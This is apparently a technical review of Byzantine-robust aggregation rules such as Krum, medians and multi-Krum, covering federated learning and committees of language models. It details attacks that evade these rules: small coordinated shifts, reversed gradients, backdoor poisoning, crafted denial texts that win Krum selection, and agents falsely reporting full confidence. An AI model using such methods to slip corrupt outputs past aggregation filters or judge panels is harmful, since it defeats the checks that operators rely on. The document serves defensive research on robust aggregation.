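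*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) tested the rules on MNIST with 20 voters. Six of them submitted the sum of all honest gradients, negated and multiplied by 10²⁰. Krum learned more slowly than the best rules but reached the same accuracy, and multi-Krum came close to the best. The mean and the medoid failed.

The medoid's failure is surprising because it should withstand a corrupt minority, such as six of 20. Numerical overflow may be the cause. The square of 10²⁰ exceeds the largest single-precision number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a program that squares the components to compute distances could give every output an infinite score. Krum would avoid this because the scores of honest outputs leave out the distant ones.

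In another test, the attack altered part of every voter's gradient, so all 20 voters were Byzantine. Krum and multi-Krum got stuck at bad solutions whatever fault bound the experimenters set. Coordinate-wise rules are more likely to work here because they need an honest majority only within each component.

A more careful attacker can succeed even alone. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), one malicious voter among ten got Krum to select its update in 26 of 40 rounds, where a random choice would have selected it in about four. The attacker achieved its aim while the model still performed well on its ordinary task, so the model's accuracy did not reveal the attack. This selection rate would be alarming for a committee that returns texts.

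### Small shifts within the honest spread

The 2017 and 2018 attacks mostly used outputs far from the honest ones, which Krum rejects most easily. *A Little Is Enough* showed in 2019 that small changes can do more harm. In its attack, the corrupt voters all submit the same vector, which differs from the honest mean by roughly one standard deviation in every component. The attacker can estimate the mean and standard deviation from the corrupt voters' own data, so it doesn't need to see the honest outputs.

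Krum tends to select such a vector because honest outputs in many dimensions are far apart. If each of d components has independent noise of standard deviation σ, two honest outputs have an expected squared distance of 2dσ². A corrupt vector shifted by σ from the honest mean in each component has the same expected squared distance from an honest output, half from the shift and half from the honest output's noise. But the corrupt vectors are identical, so the distance between them is zero. With 51 voters, ten of them corrupt, published Krum counts 39 neighbours. A corrupt output's neighbours are its nine copies and 30 honest outputs, for a score of about 60dσ², while an honest output scores about 78dσ².

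The experiments used 51 voters. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first two columns of figures below come from an attack in which 20% of the voters applied a shift of one standard deviation. The last two come from a backdoor attack, in which 12 voters used much smaller shifts to train the model to give a wrong answer whenever an image contains a certain pattern.

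| Rule | Relative loss of accuracy | Remaining accuracy | Accuracy on clean images with backdoor | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | about 43% | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% | 51.9% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% | 52.5% | 95.1% |

The trimmed mean in these tests averages the n − 2f values nearest to the median. Its losses, like the others, must be relative, because a model with 59.6% accuracy cannot lose 66 percentage points.

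Krum's remaining accuracy is almost the same as the 20.9% reached in a control experiment where every voter shifted its output by one standard deviation and the collector took the mean. This suggests that Krum selected the corrupt vector in nearly every round. Even with only 5% of the voters corrupt (two or three of 51), Krum lost a third of its accuracy.

Bulyan does worse than the trimmed mean alone because its selection stage discards many honest outputs and may keep all the corrupt ones, so twelve corrupt voters, 24% of the committee, can supply up to 48% of the outputs that reach the second stage. The mean does best because it dilutes the shift, but an attacker who knew the collector used the mean would send a larger vector.

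On MNIST, the order of the rules was the same with 12 corrupt voters and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. *A Little Is Enough* reports that Krum selected the corrupt vector, although the distance calculation above predicts that it would select an honest one, since the honest score is 74dσ² and the corrupt score 84.5dσ². Real gradients evidently don't have equal, independent noise in every component, and this can help the attacker.

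### Outputs that oppose the gradient

*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) also used the reversed gradient, but made it short instead of long. Every Byzantine voter submits −ε times the honest mean, with ε > 0. If ε is small, this vector is close to zero, so it is also close to the honest gradients when their mean is small compared with their noise. It still points the wrong way, so each step that uses it increases the training loss.

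In the nine-voter example, the honest values are 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.217, and three Byzantine voters submit −0.1. Published Krum with f = 3 scores each value against its four nearest neighbours. For each copy of −0.1, these are the other two copies and the honest values 0 and 0.02, which give a score of 0.0244. The lowest honest score is 0.0304, for the value 0, so Krum returns −0.1.

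They also prove that Krum selects the opposing vector in committees of the minimum size n = 2f + 3 when the number of honest voters satisfies

$$n-f\;>\;\frac{2(\epsilon+2)^2}{\epsilon^2}+2 .$$

The theorem assumes that every honest gradient lies within ‖x̄_S‖ of the honest mean x̄_S, and that any two honest gradients are at least ε‖x̄_S‖ apart. The first condition keeps the corrupt vector's score low, because in a committee of this size the score counts only two honest neighbours and the rest are copies of the corrupt vector. The second keeps the honest scores high, because each one adds up n − f − 2 sizeable distances. More honest voters therefore help the attacker, as long as the number of corrupt voters grows with them.

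For ε = 1, the formula requires more than 20 honest voters, which means a committee of at least 39. For ε = 0.5, it requires more than 52 honest voters. A larger ε lowers the number required, but the two distance assumptions conflict if ε is too large. Fourteen points within a distance r of their mean cannot all be more than about 1.47r from one another. Together with the formula, this limit means that the theorem covers no committee smaller than 25, with 14 honest voters and 11 Byzantine ones.

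The attack can still work below that size, as the nine-voter example shows, and with values of ε that the theorem doesn't cover. Xie and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 25 voters, 11 of them Byzantine. For 14 honest voters, the formula requires ε above 1.38, but Krum failed with small values of ε and with ε = 1. It withstood the attack at ε = 10, where the Byzantine vectors resemble the long reversed vectors of 2017.

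The coordinate-wise median has the opposite weakness. With 12 of 25 voters Byzantine, the median failed when those 12 submitted long vectors opposite to the gradient, and training stalled even when they submitted only zeros. In a five-voter example, the honest values are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and the Byzantine values are −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, an honest value with the wrong sign. With two Byzantine voters out of five, the trimmed mean is the same as the median, so it fails too.

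### Why the proofs still hold

Neither attack contradicts the theorems about Krum. In the nine-voter example, the honest standard deviation is 0.183, or 84% of the honest mean. The 2017 noise condition allows at most 9% for this committee, and the smaller noise factor derived earlier allows at most 26%, so Krum's guarantee about direction doesn't apply.

The bound on κ* applies, but it is too loose to rule out a reversed sign. For published Krum with nine voters and three faults, the bound is 18, which allows the result to differ from the honest mean by as much as 0.78. An error of only 0.217 is enough to reverse the sign, and the actual error is 0.317. The bound also fails to rule out a reversal for any committee covered by the theorem of Xie and colleagues, because their assumptions make the honest gradients so spread out that it allows an error of more than three times the length of the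 honest mean.

Xie and colleagues propose a definition of tolerance that requires the expected result to have a non-negative scalar product with the true gradient. They object that earlier guarantees only limit a distance, but Blanchard and colleagues' definition of (α, f)-Byzantine resilience already requires a positive scalar product. Xie and colleagues' stronger objection is that Krum's noise condition must fail as training converges.

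A small shift also stays well within the permitted error. A shift of one standard deviation in each component gives a ratio of squared error to honest variance of 1, while the upper bound for published Krum with 51 voters and ten faults is 8.2. A typical honest output also has a ratio of about 1, so by this measure the corrupt vector is no worse than the honest one Krum would otherwise have returned.

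The harm comes from repetition, because honest errors point in a different direction each round and largely cancel, while the corrupt voters push the same way every time. The coefficient κ* describes a single round, so it does not capture this difference. A committee that answers only one question is therefore less exposed to small numerical shifts than these training results suggest. The sign reversal also matters less for such a committee. If it is estimating a temperature and all nine values in the example are 10 degrees higher, Krum returns 9.9 instead of 10.217, which may be an acceptable error.

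### Honest voters with different data

Krum can fail without any Byzantine voter if the honest voters hold different data. Suppose ten honest voters train a model, and only three have pictures of a certain animal. Those three submit 1 in the gradient component that would teach the model to recognize the animal, and the other seven submit 0. With f = 1, Krum counts seven neighbours, so each 0 scores 1 and each 1 scores 5. Krum returns 0 in every round, and the model never learns to recognize the animal. The coordinate-wise median also returns 0, whereas the trimmed mean returns 0.25, close to the honest mean of 0.3.

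Cambus and colleagues measured a less extreme form of this problem, with ten voters, one of which was corrupt and reversed the sign of its gradient. When the honest voters had similar shares of every MNIST digit, Krum and multi-Krum performed well. When each voter had at most two of the ten digits, neither rule exceeded 50% accuracy. Cambus and colleagues attribute this to how few outputs the rules use, one for Krum and three for their multi-Krum. An honest gradient computed from two digits does little to improve the model on the other eight.

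Nearest-neighbour mixing, which averages each output with its nearest neighbours before applying a rule, helps in the animal example. With f = 1, each voter's output becomes the average of the nine nearest outputs, so the zeros become 0.22 and the ones become 0.33. Krum then returns 0.22, and the model learns the animal, though somewhat more slowly than under plain averaging.

Momentum reduces noise by having each voter submit a running average of its recent gradients. A number β between 0 and 1 sets the weight given to past gradients. While the model changes little, the averaging multiplies the noise variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β), so the standard deviation falls by a factor of about 4 for β = 0.9 and about 45 for β = 0.999. Corrupt voters then have less noise in which to hide a small shift or a short opposing vector.

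Farhadkhani and colleagues tested momentum coefficients of β = 0 and β = 0.999 on MNIST with 15 voters. Seven were Byzantine, the largest possible minority, which required more momentum and training steps than milder cases. They used both 2019 attacks, the reversed sign, and an attack that trains on wrong labels. The higher β improved accuracy for all six rules that meet their definition of resilient averaging, including modified multi-Krum with m = n − f. It didn't reliably help two rules that don't meet it.

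Moderate momentum may not be enough. *A Little Is Enough* trained its models with momentum of 0.9, and the attack still succeeded. A running average also cannot remove disagreement that comes from different data, because a voter whose data contains only two digits has only those two in every round.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Of the training experiments described here, only two used as few as ten voters, and none used three to seven. The experiments by Cambus and colleagues come closest to a small committee. Their version of Krum differs from the published rule because it sums unsquared distances to the n − f − 1 nearest outputs.

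The table gives the results with a trusted collector, ten voters and reversed signs. Two of the rules find the smallest-diameter subset and take its mean or its geometric median. For each component, the hyperbox rules compute one range from the values left after discarding extremes and another from the means or geometric medians of all subsets of n − f outputs. They then return the midpoint of the overlap between the two ranges.

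| Rule | MNIST, at most two digits per voter, two corrupt voters | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 30% | 55% |
| Multi-Krum, m = 3 | 39% | 64% |
| Mean of smallest-diameter subset | does not converge | over 67% |
| Geometric median of smallest-diameter subset | highest accuracy, but unstable | over 67% |
| Hyperbox rules | 57% | over 67% |

Averaging three outputs improves on Krum by nine percentage points in both columns. This probably understates what multi-Krum can do. With two faults among ten voters, it could have averaged up to eight outputs, which the proofs allow for the neighbour count that Cambus and colleagues use. The data is so uneven that gradients from five more voters could supply several missing digits.

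Cambus and colleagues see the MNIST results as support for their approximation ratio, which is unbounded for Krum and multi-Krum and equals 2 for the geometric median of the smallest-diameter subset. The support is weak because the mean of the same subset also has the best possible ratio for approximating the honest mean, yet it was the only rule in the table that didn't converge. Krum's reliance on a single voter's data explains its low accuracy more directly.

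They also trained models without a trusted collector, on MNIST with mildly uneven data. With one corrupt voter, the mean-based rules failed to converge, while the two rules based on geometric medians reached 77.8% and 78.8% accuracy. With two corrupt voters, the geometric-median rules reached 65% and 62%, though the first was unstable. These experiments didn't include Krum.

Bareilles and colleagues report that multi-Krum was more robust and faster than Krum in all four sets of experiments they cite, including the original ones from 2017. They add that practitioners clearly prefer multi-Krum, and that some studies of robust rules test it but not Krum. For gradients, then, the evidence for averaging several outputs is fairly consistent, even though the general bounds on κ* don't prove an advantage for most committee sizes.

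García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025), in *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance*, run Krum separately on each layer of a neural network and join the selected layers into one model. In one of their networks, a dense layer has about ten times as many parameters as a convolutional layer, so it would dominate a distance computed over the whole network, even if the smaller layer matters as much to the result.

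They also replace Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Cosine distance ignores length, so a corrupt voter could submit an enormous vector in a plausible direction. To prevent this, the collector first shortens every vector longer than the median length. For vectors of length one, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance. Published Krum therefore makes the same choice for a committee comparing unit-length text embeddings whether it sums squared Euclidean distances or cosine distances.

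García-Márquez and colleagues tested the combined method on EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (clothing), CelebA-S (faces) and CIFAR-10, both when voters had similar data and when their data differed. They report that it was more accurate than the original Krum, Bulyan and medoid rules in every scenario, by up to 16%.

The paper proves that applying a resilient rule to each layer gives a resilient rule for the whole model. For Krum, the noise must then be small compared with the gradient in every layer, which is stricter than the original condition, although the paper describes the conditions as unchanged. A layer that has almost finished learning can violate the stricter condition even when the whole model satisfies the original one. The bound on κ* carries over unchanged for Krum with Euclidean distances, because squared errors and variances both add up across layers. Applying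 the rule layer by layer also limits the attack that hides one large error among many components, since the attacker can hide it only in the noise of a single layer.

Layer-wise Krum may take one layer from one voter and the next layer from another, which produces a model that nobody submitted, so it is no longer a selection rule. Networks trained from a common starting point can usually still work when mixed this way, as the experiments show, but a text assembled from different voters' paragraphs may not be coherent.

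## Experiments with committees of language models

A committee of language models can send the collector numbers, texts or final answers. Judge models that score an essay on five criteria produce short vectors, and every rule above applies to them directly. For free text, the rules first need a distance between texts, which usually comes from an embedding model. When final answers can only match or differ, published Krum with at least 2f + 3 voters amounts to a plurality vote.

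Experiments have covered all three kinds of output, but none of the main comparisons described below includes Krum. A non-exhaustive search of one preprint archive found no study that uses Krum to choose among texts. We can therefore learn more from these experiments about Krum's assumptions than about its performance.

### Krum on five short texts

Suppose five models are asked whether a warranty covers water damage. Four are honest and say in different words that it does. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each text's vector record which words it contains, with one component per word. The squared Euclidean distance between two texts is the number of words that occur in only one of them. The cosine distance is one minus s/√(ab), where the texts have a and b distinct words and share s of them.

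Krum as published, with f = 1, adds up the distances to the two nearest texts. In the table, the Byzantine voter first answers "No" and then "Water damage is not covered by the warranty".

| Text | "No": squared Euclidean | "No": cosine | Long denial: squared Euclidean | Long denial: cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is | 7 | 1.65 | **8** | 1.40 |
| Yes, covered | 7 | 1.65 | **8** | 1.40 |
| Water damage is covered | 8 | **1.20** | **8** | 0.85 |
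| The warranty covers water damage | 11 | 1.55 | 10 | 0.92 |
| The Byzantine text | **6** | 2.00 | 9 | **0.66** |

"No" wins under Euclidean distance because short texts have few words in which to differ. Cosine distance removes this advantage, and Krum selects "Water damage is covered". But the long denial wins under cosine distance because it reuses most of the words in the two longest honest answers, and "not" adds little distance although it reverses the meaning. Under Euclidean distance, it loses to three honest texts, which tie.

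If the collector reduces each text to "yes" or "no" before comparing them, the honest answers match and both attacks fail. Embedding models capture meaning much better than word counts do, so they might solve the problem, but this has to be tested.

### Whether honest texts lie close together

In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) measured how far apart honest texts are when agents give a verdict on a claim and explain it. They built 40 attacks on ten tasks. Each attack kept the verdict of most honest agents and cited only real evidence, but corrupted the reasoning. An embedding model turned every text into a vector of length one.

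Half the honest texts were more than 30 degrees from the honest geometric median, and a tenth were more than 57 degrees away. The attacks had median angles of 33 to 49 degrees. Xu and colleagues had set their filter to accept texts within 37 degrees. It excluded many honest texts and still admitted 90% of the attacks designed to evade it.

A rough calculation, not in their paper, suggests that Krum would do badly on such texts. Suppose three of five voters are honest and the other two submit the same corrupt text. Let each honest text be at distance r from the honest centre and the corrupt text at a larger distance R, with all these deviations at right angles, as unrelated directions in many dimensions nearly are. Two honest texts then have squared distance 2r², and a corrupt and an honest text have squared distance r² + R². Modified Krum with f = 2 counts two neighbours, so an honest text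 scores 4r². A corrupt text scores only r² + R², because its copy adds nothing. The corrupt text wins whenever

$$R\;<\;\sqrt3\,r\;\approx\;1.73\,r .$$

In Xu and colleagues' data, the typical R is between 1.1 and 1.6 times the typical r. Krum would therefore select the corrupt text, even though modified Krum tolerates two faults among five voters. The proof still holds because it only limits the error to a multiple of the honest spread, which is large here. *A Little Is Enough* exploited the same weakness in training, as Xu and colleagues point out.

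Making the agents follow a stricter output format shrank the spread of the honest outputs by a factor of twenty, while the attacks stayed as far away as before. By the calculation above, Krum would then reject the attacks easily. For a committee that must use Krum on texts, changing the format may help more than changing the rule.

The other improvement was to compare word choice instead of embeddings. In a larger test with 200 attacks and 400 honest texts, Xu and colleagues allowed each filter to reject 5% of the honest texts. The embedding filter caught 0% to 8% of the attacks, depending on the type of attack, while the word-based filter caught 38% to 80%. They also claim that no filter can work on free-text explanations, but their word-based filter's results seem to contradict this. The claim is more plausible for filters that use embedding distance.

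Comparing texts also doesn't let their protocol decide more cases. They prove that if enough similar texts support a verdict to guarantee its validity, that verdict already leads by more than f votes. In their tests, the protocol and a certified majority vote accepted exactly the same tasks.

They also found a flaw in their own tie-break rule. In their example, honest agents favour "insufficient evidence" by five to three, and two Byzantine agents create a tie by voting with the three. The published rule then chooses the honest minority's verdict, and the five texts supporting it are similar enough for the protocol to certify it. Requiring a lead of at least one vote fixes this, but the share of tasks decided falls by at most two percentage points.

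### Honest specialists as outliers

Honest voters may also disagree because they have seen different evidence. *When Latent Agents Lie* tests this case on 65 questions from HiddenBench, a benchmark in which no specialist has all the evidence. About four specialists worked on each question, all running the same small model, Qwen3-4B.

Single specialists gave the exact answer 20.2% of the time, and a majority vote among them gave it 18.5% of the time (12 correct answers). Voting could not combine evidence that was split among the specialists. Accuracy rose to 23.1% (15 correct) when the specialists sent short messages to a coordinating model, and to 33.8% (22 correct) when they passed on their full key-value caches, which hold what each model has computed about the text so far. These counts are small, so the differences are uncertain. In a larger test with 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, passing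 on caches again did better than sending messages (45.0% against 24.4%).

The study then recomputed the answers with some specialists left out. Of the 21 questions that the coordinator had answered correctly from internal states, 10 had at least one specialist whose removal made the answer wrong. With text messages, this was true of 7 of the 16 questions answered correctly.

This is a serious problem for any rule that discards outliers. With four specialists and f = 1, multi-Krum with m = 3 always drops one output and Krum drops three, even when no specialist is corrupt. These rules are especially likely to drop the essential specialist's output if it is unusual because of what only that specialist has read.

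Filtering has a similar drawback when some specialists are corrupt. The study's filter rejected internal states of abnormal size and caught every crude corruption in the 65-question test. With two corrupt specialists, however, rejecting one specialist often left the other corrupt one in place, and rejecting two removed about half the evidence. An attack that kept the state's size normal passed the filter on all 65 questions.

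### Panels of judges

Judges' scores suit these rules better, because honest judges assess the same text on the same scale and the collector can return a blend of their scores. Collectors usually average the scores. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), a paper accepted at an ICML workshop, replaces the average with the geometric median.

They prove that the average has unbounded bias. Let N judges score a text whose true score is y*, and suppose judge i fails with probability α_i, in which case its expected score is μ_i. The expected error of the average is then

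$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,(\mu_i-y^*) .$$

As with any fixed-weight average, a single judge with some chance of failing can make this arbitrarily large, however big the panel is.

The theorem assumes that the collector accepts any number. If the collector rejects scores outside a scale from 0 to 4, one corrupt judge among three can shift the average by at most 4/3 of a point per criterion. A range check therefore removes much of the risk from extreme scores.

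Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 open-weight models of 4 to 675 billion parameters on three benchmarks, HelpSteer 2, HelpSteer 3 and UltraFeedback. They formed committees of three and corrupted each score at random, with a probability of up to 50%. The most extreme result came on HelpSteer 2, when 40% of scores were corrupted with enormous out-of-range values. The average then had a typical error (root mean square) of 4,951, compared with 9.2 for the geometric median. Even 9.2 is larger than any error possible within that benchmark's scale. At this rate, at least two of the three judges are corrupt 35% of the time, and no rule can withstand a corrupt majority.

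A more realistic attack set each corrupted criterion to the lowest or highest permitted score at random. With 30% of scores corrupted on HelpSteer 2, a committee with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. The largest single judge, with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55. Its scores were also corrupted 30% of the time, so the comparison shows the value of having several judges more than the quality of small ones. Without corruption, the geometric median increased the error by at most 6.4% and typically by 0.9%. When the faulty judges were merely imprecise, the average did slightly better.

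The coordinate-wise median matched the geometric median except in the attack with random extremes. Acharya and colleagues explain the exception with the example of a corrupt score of (0, 5) when the truth is (2.5, 2.5), which looks normal on each criterion but not as a pair. This explanation is incomplete, because both medians return (2.4, 2.6) if the two honest judges submit (2.4, 2.6) and (2.6, 2.4). The geometric median's advantage may come from cases in which two of the three judges are corrupt.

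Judges also fail without an attacker. When a program cannot read a judge's reply, it may record zero for every criterion. This happened to 0.6% of scores on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, where the rate for the smallest judge was 33%.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* describes DecentLLMs, a system in which evaluator models score each worker model's answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria. The system combines the evaluators' scores with the geometric median and returns the answer with the highest combined score.

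On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, DecentLLMs chose a correct answer 71 times. The paper reports 64 and 50 correct answers for two systems in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. The paper assumes, without running the votes, that they would accept answers ranked about a third and halfway down the list, so the comparison mainly shows that top-ranked answers are better than lower-ranked ones.

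The robustness test used one question, nine honest workers, one Byzantine worker and eight honest evaluators. Up to seven Byzantine evaluators then joined, giving full marks to the Byzantine worker's answer and zero to the rest. The system chose a correct answer with up to six Byzantine evaluators, but with seven it chose the Byzantine answer, although honest evaluators were still in the majority.

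The published scores allow a comparison with simpler rules if we assume that every added Byzantine evaluator scores in the same way. The eight honest evaluators gave the best answer a total of 710 points and the Byzantine answer 181. Each Byzantine evaluator adds 100 points to the Byzantine answer, so a plain average would have chosen correctly with up to five of them. The ordinary median of each answer's total score would have worked even with seven, giving 66 to two correct answers and 39 to the Byzantine one. The geometric median tolerated six Byzantine evaluators on this question, one more than the average and one fewer than the ordinary median.

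*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* criticizes DecentLLMs as brittle when scores vary widely, though it mistakenly calls the DecentLLMs rule a geometric mean. The DecentLLMs paper accepts that disagreement among honest evaluators helps an attacker and suggests letting the evaluators debate first. The failure with seven is probably an example of this, since honest vectors pointing in different directions partly cancel, while identical Byzantine ones don't.

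A bound that Acharya and colleagues take from earlier work shows how much the spread matters. If a share 1 − α of the scores lies within a distance r of the truth, with α below one half, the geometric median lies within

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}}\;r$$

of it. This is 1.15r with one corrupt judge out of three and 2.07r with seven out of 15. The criticism is therefore correct, but it isn't specific to the geometric median, because every rule's worst-case error grows with the honest spread.

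DecentLLMs rejected Krum without testing it, on the grounds that the geometric median tolerates more faults. This is true of Krum as published, but modified Krum tolerates any corrupt minority, as the geometric median does.

### Answers weighted by confidence

Some systems weight each voter's answer by how confident the voter is. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reports that such a scheme works with six Byzantine agents out of seven. The proof that no rule tolerates a corrupt majority does not apply here, because it assumes that the collector has only the answers, and this collector also has a confidence value for each one.

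Each agent first adopts a neighbour's answer if that answer has a higher confidence than its own. The system then averages the confidence of each answer's supporters and returns the answer with the highest average. In one example, six agents give the wrong answer with a confidence of 0.005 and one gives the right answer with 0.656, so the system returns the right answer.

Zheng and colleagues obtained the confidence values in two ways. The first used a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer is correct. With every agent connected to every other, this method got every question right in both arithmetic (GSM8K) and a test of safe behaviour (XSTest). In the second, the models stated their own confidence, and accuracy was 90% in arithmetic and 30% in the safety test.

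The evidence for tolerating six faults out of seven is weak. Each task had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues picked because strong models answer them well and weak ones don't. Their "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that did not try to deceive. The experiment therefore tests whether confidence can separate a strong model from weak ones on favourable questions. A single agent that lies about its confidence can defeat the scheme, because the average does not depend on how many agents support an answer.

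*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested committees of seven agents, each with four strong agents, two weak ones and an adversary that always reported a confidence of 1.0. With all agents connected, the confidence-weighted scheme answered 43% of 100 mathematics problems and 17% of 30 commonsense questions correctly. The paper's own protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, got 80% and 83% right.

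In that protocol, each agent scores the answers it receives and ignores the senders' claimed confidence. It discards up to F answers that score below its own, with F = 3 in these tests, and writes a new answer from the rest. If no more than F of its neighbours are faulty, every answer it keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. But the agent assigns these scores itself, so it can keep a wrong answer that looks convincing. The protocol is also a form of fusion, so it doesn't preserve any submitted text.

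### Models that make the same mistake

All these methods become less reliable when honest models share an error. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so a correct answer lost the vote on about 14% of the questions.

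The comparison with the best model is slightly unfair to voting, since a user has to know in advance which model is best. The study also concludes that no unsupervised rule can recover the discarded answers, but a test of majority voting can't establish that. The result is still discouraging for rules that favour the tightest group, such as Krum, because on most of the questions that the vote got wrong, the largest group presumably consisted of honest models with the same misconception.

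Language models also make similar errors in open-ended forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of any two. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. The three models come from different companies, so choosing different suppliers does not ensure independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors agree more when the models share a developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. Replacing weak models with better ones may therefore reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to outvote.

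Acharya and colleagues measured correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between their judges' scores. If γ is the correlation between any two judges, averaging N of them reduces noise only as much as averaging

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\gamma}$$

independent judges. By this formula, a committee of five is worth between 1.3 and 1.7 independent judges.

The effect on f is different, because f must be at least the number of voters who are wrong at the same time. Suppose each of five voters is wrong 10% of the time. In a simple model, all five copy a single voter's result with probability ρ and otherwise err independently, so the correlation between any two voters' errors is ρ.

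| Correlation ρ | Chance that more than one is wrong (f = 1 is too low) | Chance that more than two are wrong (f = 2 is too low) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| 0.77 | 9.6% | 7.9% |

Raising f from 1 to 2 makes it about ten times less likely that the faults exceed the bound if errors are independent, but hardly helps if their correlation is 0.77, because when two voters are wrong, the others usually are too. The beta-binomial, another standard model of correlated errors, gives 12% and 10% for the last row. These figures are only illustrative, since the published correlations are for scores and the size of forecasting errors, not whether an answer is right or wrong.

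No rule that sees only the outputs of five voters can tolerate more than two faults, so f cannot exceed two. The proofs guarantee only that the result stays close to the mean of the honest models' outputs, which is wrong if most of those models share an error.

The composition of the committee matters more than the choice between f = 1 and f = 2. If two of the five voters run the same base model, a flaw in that model can produce two faults at once, so the collector should set f = 2 and use a rule that tolerates two faults among five, such as modified Krum. If three voters run the same model, a single flaw can corrupt the majority, and no value of f protects against that.
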